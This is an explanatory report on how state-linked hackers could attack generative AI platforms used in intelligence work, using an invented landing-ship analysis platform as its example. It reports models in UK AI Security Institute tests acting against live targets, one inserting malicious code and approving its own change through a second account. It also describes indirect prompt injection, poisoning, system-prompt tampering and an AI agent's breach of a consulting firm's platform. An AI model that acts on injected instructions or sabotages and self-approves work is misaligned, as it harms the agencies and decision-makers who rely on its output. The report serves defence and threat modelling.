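# State-Linked Attacks on Generative AI Used in Intelligence Work

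## Generative AI in intelligence work and the state-linked groups that may attack it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Since about 2023, intelligence agencies in several countries have used it to search large collections of material, translate foreign languages, summarise documents and draft reports. Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run that model.

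Governments have hacked one another's intelligence agencies for decades, and an agency's AI system gives them another target. The system holds the agency's documents and its analysts' questions in one place, and it processes material that outsiders wrote. An intruder might steal its data, manipulate its output or shut it down. It is hard to establish from public information how often attackers have tried, because agencies disclose little about their systems and even less about break-ins.

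### From question to report

*ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation of the senses. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. The intelligence workflow is the series of steps the service follows: setting questions, collecting, processing and analysing material, and delivering a report.

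Suppose a defence minister wants to know whether a foreign navy is building more landing ships. An analyst first breaks that into smaller questions, such as which shipyards could do the work and how many hulls they have started. A language model can propose such questions, explain unfamiliar naval engineering and supply search terms in the country's language.

The next step is collection, which draws on human sources, intercepted communications, the service's own satellites and open-source intelligence (OSINT). OSINT comes from public or commercially sold material such as news, satellite images and data brokers' files. As Bloomberg's *CIA Builds Own ChatGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China* (2023) noted, US agencies count purchased data as open source even when only governments can buy it, and the purchases include location records from mobile phones. Generative models can write searches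 and monitor thousands of local news sites for a term such as a shipyard's name, though they do not recruit human sources.

Generative AI contributes most during processing, which turns the collected material into something an analyst can read. The model transcribes a radio interview, translates a trade magazine, extracts dates and places from port notices and discards irrelevant material. During analysis, the analyst puts questions to the material, compares accounts and tests rival explanations. The model can help by finding passages, pointing out contradictions or suggesting an explanation nobody had considered. For delivery, it drafts and edits the report, and the minister's staff could use a chatbot to question the material themselves.

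An error made early in these steps can carry through to the later ones. If the model mistranslates "refit" as "build", an analyst who reads only the English summary has no reason to doubt it, and the final report repeats the mistake with no sign of where it came from. An attacker who can cause such an error on purpose could corrupt the report without editing it directly.

### What agencies use and what they plan

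The CIA has been comparatively open about its use of generative AI. Its Open Source Enterprise, the unit that gathers public material for the US agencies, launched a generative AI platform for following world events at the end of the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*, a commentary in the CIA's journal. The unit's director, Randy Nixon, told Bloomberg that collection had grown so much that customers sometimes could not use the result. According to the Aspen Institute (2024), the unit's platform, OSIRIS, uses a language model to condense large volumes of open-source material, much of it already processed by other AI tools, and lets users ask questions through a chatbot. Agencies across the US intelligence community share the platform. In *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, also in the CIA's journal, Emily Harding argued for using OSIRIS more widely to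 summarise, translate and distribute material.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's headline, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), makes a stronger claim. The weaker reading is safer, because Ellis's words as Defense One gives them do not rule out that a person chose the question or checked the draft.

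Ellis also said in the speech that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analysis platforms would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's standards for sourcing and argument. Semafor reported that this would happen within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. An agent is a model that can take actions through tools, such as searching, running code or sending messages, and this difference from a chatbot matters a good deal for security.

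Other US agencies have announced more uses of AI than they have demonstrated. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wants AI to help its analysts get through data in far less time than the days or weeks some tasks now take. This stated aim does not show that the NSA already uses AI this way. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the agency also plans a mission centre for AI, due to reach full capacity in January 2027.

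In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect it from foreign theft and manipulation (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, agencies got 120 days to revise their buying rules so that they can quickly bring in models from several vendors. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that a risk-free approach to emerging technology does not exist and that the agency cannot wait for one (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

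The largest deployment is in the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. It opened its GenAI.mil platform on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on staff computers that day, and that at least one senior army official wondered whether hackers had put it there. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed in August 2026.

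Counts of GenAI.mil's users differ. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said in September that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, reports a higher figure from another official. Both figures are large, but little of this use is intelligence work. A person familiar with the uses told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and includes much routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

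The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders combine sensor data and find targets, is closer to intelligence work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that commercial models already run in Maven and other classified systems. In *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, the Department of War says eight companies will supply their technology for classified networks and names intelligence as one of three purposes. According to the official Harper quotes, the department was still planning in September to deploy these models broadly across its secret and top-secret networks.

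Official descriptions can overstate what the product does. The department says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, but an official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent, "I can't build agents." Both may be true if the department counts a saved set of instructions as an agent, but then the number is a poor measure of how many systems can act on their own.

Britain has disclosed less. In September 2024, Richard Moore, then chief of the foreign intelligence service MI6, and William Burns, then CIA director, wrote in the *Financial Times* that both services used generative AI for tasks such as summarising. Semafor also mentions in passing that MI6 was using AI that year. There is no public information on which systems MI6 runs or what material it uses them on.

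Recorded Future, a US company that studies security threats, searched the military press, academic papers, patent applications, purchase records and contractors' publicity for signs that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses generative AI in intelligence. The resulting study, *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), concludes from the PLA's own patent applications that it has designed such tools. It says the PLA has "likely" bought some, and that the PLA and Chinese defence companies have "very likely" adapted both foreign and Chinese models. Its judgement that the PLA uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for intelligence is based on a contractor's claim to have supplied one, and Haver warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate.

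Two documents in the study illustrate the gap between ambition and use. In a patent application of December 2024, a state-owned defence institute proposed training one model on five kinds of intelligence, from spies' reports to satellite data, to serve every step of the workflow. Six months earlier, PLA and university researchers had built an OSINT model on top of Llama, a free model from the US company Meta. They wrote that current models invent facts too often for direct use in OSINT. PLA authors also worry that foreign services will use AI to plant convincing fakes in the open sources the PLA reads, and Western agencies have the same fear about China.

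### An imaginary platform and its parts

No agency has published the design of its system, so this section uses an invented example. A Western intelligence service has built a platform for its open-source analysts, somewhat like OSIRIS but with agents added. An analyst working on the landing ships types, "What has changed at the northern shipyard since March?" The platform's retrieval system has already split every stored document into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes an answer from those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

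| Part of the example platform | What it does | Contact with the public internet |
|---|---|---|
| Web and commercial feeds | Bring in news, social media posts, satellite images and brokers' data | Direct; strangers write much of the content |
| Document store | Keeps what the feeds deliver, along with the service's own notes | Indirect, through the feeds |
| Retrieval system | Picks passages and passes them to the model | Indirect, through the store |
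| Model | Writes answers, summaries and drafts | None if the service runs it on a closed network; more if a supplier hosts it |
| Agent tools | Open web pages, run code, send drafts to colleagues | Direct for any tool that goes online |
| User accounts | Let analysts and administrators in | Direct if they can log in from outside |
| Query log | Stores what users asked and what the system answered | None by design, though a supplier may hold a copy |
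| Outside suppliers | Provide the model, data, hosting and repairs | Direct; their own offices and staff are online |

Real systems are starting to resemble the one in the table. In June 2026 the Department of War (2026) began to connect GAMECHANGER, its search engine for policy documents, to GenAI.mil. This links a document store to a set of language models. The suppliers' row also has a real counterpart. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon spent much of 2026 moving its classified work off Anthropic's models, and its technology chief told Vincent that depending on a single model had been a mistake.

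The platform's access to web pages and tools makes it useful but also exposes it to attack. A model that reads retrieved web pages can receive hostile instructions from anyone who can put text on those pages, not only from its user. That text arrives in the same stream as the analyst's question, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. If it has tools, it may act on what it read. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security research, argues that defences built for models that only take in and return text do not carry over well to models that are connected and can act.

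### Classified and unclassified networks

The network an agency uses for such a platform matters as much as how it builds the platform. Unclassified government networks connect to the internet, behind various protections, and may still hold sensitive material. GenAI.mil's ChatGPT and Grok, for instance, are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's term for information that is sensitive but not secret. The US military's classified networks, SIPR for secret material and JWICS for top secret, are separate, with their own computers and encrypted lines. Files move between them and the outside only through guarded transfer points.

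This leaves an intruder abroad with no login page on which to try stolen passwords and no simple way to send copied files home. When hackers breached an unclassified system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2026, classified systems were unaffected, according to a source in DiMolfetta's (2026) *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*.

Isolation does much less to stop threats that arrive through approved channels. If the service moves its example platform to a classified network, the platform will still need its news feeds, and false articles can still pass through the guarded transfer point. The model also comes from a supplier whose own computers are online. The separation is imperfect, too. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed in 2010 that an infected flash drive had carried a foreign intelligence service's spying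 software into classified US military networks in 2008. A breach of a closed network could also do more harm, because an agency that trusts the network will put its secrets there.

### Who the attackers are

A state-linked actor is a hacking group that works for a government or in its interest. Some are military or intelligence units, and others are contractors. An advanced persistent threat, or APT, is a skilled and well-resourced group that seeks long-term hidden access to chosen targets. Most APTs are state-linked, but a government contractor that runs only crude campaigns is a state-linked actor without being an APT.

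Attribution means deciding who was behind an intrusion, and with what confidence. Investigators compare the attackers' software, the servers they rented, their choice of victims and sometimes their working hours with those of earlier cases. Technology companies add telemetry, the records of activity they collect from their own products and customers. Governments may also hold secret evidence, so outsiders have to take their conclusions partly on trust.

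Western assessments focus mainly on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) told a House committee in March that US agencies expect all four to keep breaking into American networks. She said these states and criminal gangs do so to collect intelligence, prepare for later disruption, or make money. The mix of motives varies by country.

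Groups tied to China steal political, military and commercial secrets on a large scale, and they also prepare for a crisis. According to MeriTalk's summary of the 2025 US threat assessment, the Volt Typhoon campaign gained access to critical infrastructure for use in a conflict. The assessment also describes the compromise of US telecommunications networks. US agencies judge that China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, which gives it a further reason to take an interest in the technology.

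Gabbard ranked Russia and China as the most persistent and active threats. Russian groups spy on governments, and some also sabotage systems. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the espionage campaign, discovered in 2020, that reached government departments through updates to SolarWinds software. It also blamed Russian military intelligence for cutting off electricity in Ukraine in 2015.

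North Korea's hackers also spy, but they stand out for theft. They probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, by the US estimate, and the money helps pay for the regime's weapons programme.

Iran's groups target dissidents and regional rivals, destroy data, and leak stolen material to embarrass opponents. US agencies blamed Iran for hacking Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign. Gabbard said little specifically about Iranian hacking. She said Iran was in open conflict with the United States and had lost most of its conventional means of projecting military power, but that it and its proxies were still attacking US and allied interests in the Middle East. Hacking may well be one of the cheaper options Iran has left.

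### Theft, corruption and disruption

Such a group could attack the example platform in three ways, which correspond to the confidentiality, integrity and availability that security engineers try to protect. The first, theft, means copying the document store, the query log or the model's weights. An outsider can also approximate a model without breaking in, by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers, which researchers call model extraction or distillation.

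Corruption means making the platform give wrong answers or do the wrong thing. In poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data or the document store so that the model later gives the answers the attacker wants. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page about the shipyard, and the model follows them as if the analyst had typed them. Disruption means stopping or slowing the system by flooding it with work, deleting its data or disabling a supplier. An agency notices disruption at once, but corruption can go undetected for months, or even indefinitely, if the answers stay plausible.

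All of these treat the AI system as a target. Much public discussion of AI and hacking is instead about attackers using AI as a tool, for example to write deceptive emails or look for software flaws. Gabbard cited a case from August 2025 in which hackers used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. Such cases show what attackers can do with a model, but however many there are, they are not evidence that anyone has broken into a model that an intelligence agency relies on.

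The same operation can use AI as a tool and also target an AI system. A group might use a language model to write several hundred false reports about the northern shipyard and post them where the platform's feeds will collect them. Evidence that a model can write such reports cheaply does not show whether the platform would treat them as true or whether the analyst using it would believe them.

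## What a state-linked intruder stands to gain

Hacking groups seldom explain how they choose their targets, so the theoretical case for attacking an intelligence agency's AI system rests on what the system holds, who relies on it and what a foreign government could do with it. This reasoning can show that a target is valuable, but not that anyone has tried to attack it. In the landing-ship example, suppose the intruder works for the country that owns the northern shipyard.

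### The parts and their value

The query log may be the most valuable thing on the platform to an intruder. From it the intruder's service would learn that the analysts are watching the northern yard, when they started, what they suspect and what they have not asked about. If the log contains no question about a second yard in the south, the navy can build there with less fear of discovery. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress making the same point about the November breach, that analysts' searches give "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". Any search tool's log would reveal this, but a chatbot's log is likely to reveal more, because people type whole questions into a chatbot and often explain why they are asking.

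An intruder who gets into the document store does not have to break into many places. Much of the material there is public or on sale, but the service's choice of documents and its own notes are not.

A commercial case gives an idea of how much an intruder could gain. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, from March 2026, describes how the security company pointed its own AI agent at Lilli, the platform McKinsey's consultants use to search internal research and analyse documents. Within two hours the agent could read and change the entire production database. It found 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 3.68 million passages ready for retrieval, and it could see what individual employees had searched for. These figures come from CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing. McKinsey closed the holes the day after the warning and, according to Wharton's *Developments in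 Accountable AI*, reported no evidence of access to client data. The agent got in through an old and common kind of web flaw, but the AI platform meant that the flaw exposed far more data. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by the trade site The Stack, attributed the breach to "classic AppSec [application security] failures that just happened to reach an AI system".

To fetch data and run tools, a platform also stores the passwords and digital keys it uses to log in to data sellers, hosting accounts and perhaps the agency's mail. An intruder who copies them can enter those systems too. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a study from the US Sandia National Laboratories, describes a case from late 2022 in which attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building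 AI models. On machines that installed it, the package collected user names, system files and environment variables, which are settings where programmers often keep such keys.

The system prompt is the text an operator places ahead of every conversation to set the model's behaviour. CodeWall found 95 sets of these instructions and settings for Lilli, and its agent could have rewritten the prompts without touching any program code. A single edit would have changed the answers of a tool built for more than 43,000 people. On the landing-ship platform, one added line could make the model treat ambiguous dockside activity as repair work. Every analyst would then get slightly wrong answers, even though the documents were intact. CodeWall says such an edit leaves no trace in the logs, but an agency can catch it by keeping dated copies of its prompts and comparing them.

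An intruder could gain the most by corrupting the platform's output, because a false judgement about the shipyard may reach the defence minister and change a decision. The analyst or an editor could catch the error first, especially if a satellite image shows a new hull. If neither does, and the analyst files the report in the document store, the platform may later retrieve it as evidence for the same false claim.

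The more an agency relies on the platform, the more an attacker gains from an outage. In the first months analysts can go back to their old search tools, but after several years the agency may have let its translators go. Smith and Ingram point out that slowing a system down or flooding it with false alarms can make it as useless as switching it off. After the November breach, an official said that critical capabilities had suffered no disruption, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), though a source told Starks that there had been some disruption. Whether an agency could give the same assurance in five years depends on the fallbacks it keeps.

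The model's weights are also worth stealing, and experts have proposed graded security levels to protect them. But the service in the example got its model from a supplier, so the supplier would be a more sensible target for a thief.

### How the platform differs from a database

Spies have stolen databases for decades, and an ordinary database has most of the parts above. One difference is that an AI platform is exposed to indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to prevent by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, text that someone types into a web form runs as a command to the database. Developers can prevent this by passing user input separately, as data that the database engine will never execute. A language model has no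 such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

The agent's designer decides how much authority there is to misuse. If the agent works with the analyst's permissions, a hidden instruction on a web page can reach whatever the analyst can reach. David C passes on a simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have only the privileges that person should have. This is workable for an email assistant, but on an open-source intelligence platform the text comes from the whole internet, and strangers should have no access to an intelligence service's notes or mail. Under that rule, an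 agent could read web pages or act on the service's behalf, but not both in the same task, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

Asking a person to approve each action offers limited protection. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that hide what the user is agreeing to. Someone who approves "Schedule follow-up emails" may trigger five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records.

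The platform also combines scattered facts. Aggregation risk is the danger that individually harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that connect models to tools, gives the example of an agent that can see a person's calendar, location data and public health records. An appointment with a "Dr. Smith", a visit to a medical building and the health records together reveal treatment for a particular illness. An order for satellite images, a request for a dialect translator and a note on shift patterns may each look dull, but together they might point to a human source inside the shipyard. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, argues that models with search tools make combining information much easier, even for people without technical skills. By its count, only 0.2% of published work studies the risk,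 so there is little evidence on how much more a thief could learn this way.

An intruder with a working login could have the platform combine information from many passages. Asking which shipyards the service has stopped following, for example, takes seconds and looks like an analyst's normal work, whereas copying millions of passages takes time and creates network traffic that a defender may notice.

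Finally, such a system is hard to audit. After a break-in, a database administrator can find altered rows by comparing the tables with a backup. A wrong answer from a language model is weaker evidence of tampering, since the model may have made a mistake and may answer differently the next time. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that the opacity of deep-learning systems can complicate both incident response and forensic work. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output along with every use of a tool, including failed ones, because attackers will probably need several tries. This is good advice, but a complete audit trail includes a complete query log, so the service would be storing more of what a foreign intruder most wants to read.

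### What threat-modelling methods catch

Threat modelling means working through a system's design on paper to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Engineers usually draw the system's parts and the data flows between them, then check each against a list of possible threats. The best-known list is Microsoft's STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Many of the threats to the landing-ship platform fit these categories. Stealing a query log is information disclosure, editing a system prompt is tampering, and causing an outage is denial of service.

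STRIDE is less suited to attacks that influence a model's reasoning because it assumes a system that behaves predictably, according to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), though its six categories remain useful for sorting threats. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested this on a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. STRIDE-GPT, a tool that automates STRIDE analysis, fully or partly found 32 of the 48 threats in a catalogue that the researchers had derived from MAESTRO, a method designed for agents. A language model judged the matches, so the count is approximate.

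Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, compared three threat-modeling methods adapted to AI. They chose the methods from eight studies, which they had selected from the 337 returned by a literature search in June 2025. AIaaS adds attacks on models to STRIDE's lists. ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software, marks prompts and pre-trained models on the system diagram and draws on public catalogues of AI attacks. The team applied all three to one company's business-intelligence system, which takes in customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports. This system broadly resembles the landing-ship platform, since both turn outsiders' text into a report that someone will act on.

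The team checked the results against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks compiled by security practitioners. All three methods identified the risks of poisoning, leaks of sensitive information, and attacks that overload the model. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI also identified prompt injection, which AIaaS missed. None of the methods identified risks in five of the ten categories: supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output by other software, agents with too much power, leaks of the system prompt, and misinformation. The remaining category, which concerns the numerical indexes behind retrieval systems, did not apply to the company's software but would apply to an intelligence platform.

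Seven members of the company's development team then read a summary and rated the methods, preferring ThreatFinderAI on every measure. All three methods got their lowest marks for spotting threats that arise from how people use a system. One case study, with raters who had not applied the methods themselves, is weak evidence for ranking the three. The gaps all three methods share matter more, because an intelligence platform depends on outside suppliers, uses agents, and serves busy readers who may trust a fluent answer.

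Broader security frameworks also leave gaps. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 of them against 193 threats to systems in which several agents cooperate, and the best, from OWASP, reached 65.3%. That figure is probably the share of possible points it earned, since the paper also finds that no framework covers most of any single category. The frameworks scored worst on data leakage and unpredictable behaviour. A generative model helped to write the threat list, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

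Smith and Ingram's Sandia survey is wider in scope. It covers an AI system from data collection through development and deployment to maintenance, and divides the possible targets into trained models, data, software, run-time environments and hardware. It mentions that in early 2024 Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, was found to host more than 100 malicious models that could run an attacker's code on the user's machine. An attack can also take effect when engineers compress a finished model to fit smaller computers, or come through tampered chips.

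Smith and Ingram write that attackers are shifting from gaining access and stealing data towards manipulating what AI systems produce. Their evidence comes from laboratory work, disclosed flaws, a few real incidents and their own experience. It shows that such attacks are possible, but not how many attackers have changed their aims. They are more convincing when they argue that, for someone who already has access to the network, a conventional attack on the files and software around a model is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that dominate the academic literature.

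### A worked comparison

A hacking group has limited staff and must choose where to use them. Suppose the shipyard country's service is considering three operations: phishing one analyst, which means sending a deceptive message to get a password; breaching the whole platform; or planting false documents where the platform's feeds will collect them. It could compare them with this sum:

expected gain = (value × chance of success) − cost − (chance of discovery × damage from discovery)

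The damage from being discovered includes lost access, hacking tools that no longer work and diplomatic trouble. All the numbers below are invented, and the points are arbitrary.

| Operation | Value if it works | Chance of success | Cost | Expected price of discovery | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phish one analyst | 20 | 40% | 1 | 50% × 4 = 2 | 5 |
| Breach the platform | 200 | 12% | 8 | 40% × 15 = 6 | 10 |
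| Plant documents | 100 | 3% | 1 | 20% × 5 = 1 | 1 |

The 3% estimate for planting documents is the product of the probabilities of five steps: the feeds collect the documents (80%), the retrieval system picks them for the right question (50%), the model repeats their claim (50%), the analyst believes it (30%), and the claim reaches the minister and changes a decision (50%). Experiments that report high success rates for poisoning usually measure only the middle steps.

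Breaching the platform has the highest expected gain, but that ranking depends on its 12% chance of success. At 9.5% it only ties with phishing one analyst, and at 7% its expected gain is zero. Outsiders know very little about the chance of success at any real agency, and moving the platform to a closed network could lower it a great deal. Planting documents would need a 12% chance of success to match the breach, but its chance would rise only to 10% even if analysts believed every false answer.

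Measuring gain by effort instead of by attempt also changes the ranking. Eight phishing attempts take as much effort as one attempted breach and would gain 40 points if they were independent. The actual gain would be lower, because analysts' mailboxes overlap and the first analyst to become suspicious will warn the others. Phishing still arguably ranks first, partly because the larger breach may begin with a stolen password.

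### Why an intruder might not bother

Conventional theft may also give the intruder everything it needs. A foreign service that already reads the defence minister's email receives the finished report on the shipyard, with the sorting and checking already done. The query log would also show what the analysts considered and left out, but that extra detail may not justify a difficult new operation.

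The effects of corrupting a system are hard to control. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that when an operation secretly turns an opponent's systems against it, more speed, intensity or control tends to mean less of the other two. Maschmeyer finds that this trade-off limited the strategic value of cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including five major disruptive ones. Healey (2022) objected that this assessment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that hacking becomes less attractive as the goal becomes more important and urgent. The theory covers manipulation, disruption and damage, so it gives no reason to expect intruders to do less covert intelligence collection.

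Planted documents about the shipyard would have the same problem. A group that posts hundreds of false articles in a week has little control over which ones the platform retrieves or who else believes them, and its own government's analysts may read the same sources.

The group would also struggle to find out whether the trick had worked, because it cannot see the platform's answer. If the minister then does nothing about the landing ships, the reason could be the false articles or the budget. To check, the group would need access to the platform, and it would risk losing that access by corrupting the answers.

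*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a way to calculate whether that risk is worth taking. In its model, the Stealth (S) of a hidden way into a system is the chance that it still works a year later if the attacker uses it now. Its Persistence (P) is the same chance if the attacker leaves it alone. If V is the total expected value of the access and w is the discount factor for gains a year later, using the access today reduces expected future value by w(P − S)V. The attacker should act only when today's stakes are at least that high.

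In the example, the stakes each year are like the roll of a die, from 1 to 6, with w at 0.9 and Persistence at 0.8. If using the access halves its chance of survival, so that S is 0.4, then V is 5.77 and each use lowers the expected future value of the access by about 2.1. The attacker should therefore wait for a year when the stakes are 3 or more. If S is 0.7, each use lowers that value by only about 0.85, and the attacker should use the access every year.

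Reading the query log is likely to have high Stealth. Corrupting answers is likely to have less, since every false answer that contradicts a satellite image gives someone a reason to investigate. Axelrod and Iliev compare the timing problem to using a double agent to mislead an enemy, where it is best to wait for an important occasion but not so long that the enemy discovers the agent. They also show that waiting is more valuable when a few rare events matter far more than the rest. A spy service with access to the landing-ship platform would have good reason to read the log for years and wait to corrupt any answers until the week the ships sail.

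## Official threat assessments and expert security ratings

Western governments' published threat assessments should be better evidence than arguments about what a hacking group might gain, because governments can intercept the group's messages and examine the computers it breaks into. On attacks against AI systems, however, these assessments contain many warnings and almost no confirmed cases.

### What governments have said

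The US intelligence agencies published their latest Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March 2026. It covers AI and quantum computing in a chapter on technological challenges, according to Wang's *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026). Presenting it to the Senate that day, Gabbard (2026) said that AI would "likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain" and make both attackers and defenders faster. She also mentioned the use of AI in weapons design and targeting, and machines that might act on their own against American interests. Her one example of an attack involving AI was the extortion case of August 2025, in which the attackers used AI as a tool. She did not mention foreign groups breaking into, misleading or disabling the AI systems that agencies use.

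Her silence is weak evidence that no such attacks have happened, because a short public statement that also covers drug cartels and the Arctic leaves out a great deal. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised the full assessment's analysis of cyber threats but criticized it for hedging on specific ongoing operations.

The previous year's assessment warned that the PLA likely planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people, according to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*. This warning matters to anyone who collects foreign news. The 2026 edition omits disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies may think the danger has shrunk, or they may have had other priorities. Gabbard told senators that the assessment follows the order of President Trump's National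 Security Strategy, so the space a threat gets depends partly on policy.

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, lists four ways to exploit an AI system to reach the systems connected to it: direct prompt injection (where the user types the hostile instructions), indirect prompt injection, ordinary software flaws and attacks through suppliers. The NCSC says these techniques are "already capable" of working and forecasts that attackers "will almost certainly exploit" the opening, but it does not report that a state-linked actor has done so.

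The NCSC says attackers are almost certainly already using AI to research victims, look for software flaws, write deceptive messages and sort through stolen data. Its assessment excludes influence operations, so it does not address whether a foreign service might publish false shipyard articles for an intelligence platform to collect.

The NSA, the US civilian cyber defence agency CISA and their allies also publish joint guidance. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) tells developers to check where their models, data and software come from. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run a model someone else built, like the service in the landing-ship example. *AI Data Security* (2025) deals with tampering and recommends recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. All three give engineering advice about what an attacker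 could do and do not record state attacks. Their advice also has limits for open-source intelligence, because a valid signature on a news article shows that nobody has altered it since the publisher signed it, but the publisher may have been lying.

### How to read "likely" and "high confidence"

Words such as "likely" have fixed meanings in these assessments. British analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick, and American analysts follow a similar one in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

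| British term | Chance | Nearest US term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

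Some of these terms are misleading if read as ordinary English. The NCSC sees a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The phrase means nearly even odds, which is more likely than it sounds. The estimate also assumes that defences lag or stay as they are.

The NCSC also judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, but later events have cast doubt on that forecast. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 on models with internet access and without their usual safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, the models acted against real targets on the live internet. One model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change. These actions fall short of a complete operation by a skilled state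 service. Even a complete operation would not prove the NCSC wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

Confidence describes how good the evidence is, which is separate from likelihood. An agency might judge an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one informant. It could also have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. Under the US directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

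Companies use intelligence agencies' terms for confidence without being bound by the agencies' rules. When Anthropic reported an AI-run espionage campaign in November 2025, it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The phrase suggests an intelligence agency's standard of evidence, but the company decides what it means.

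The NCSC says it combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, but it does not say which of these supports each judgement. Its forecast about attacks on AI systems might have come from an intercepted order or from published experiments. If it came from the experiments, a reader who treats them and the official warning as independent evidence is counting the experiments twice.

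### RAND's attackers and security levels

Threat assessments describe attackers, while a framework from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, rates defences. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues divided attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could devote to a single operation.

| Class | Type of operation | Upper limit, roughly |
|---|---|---|
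| 1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
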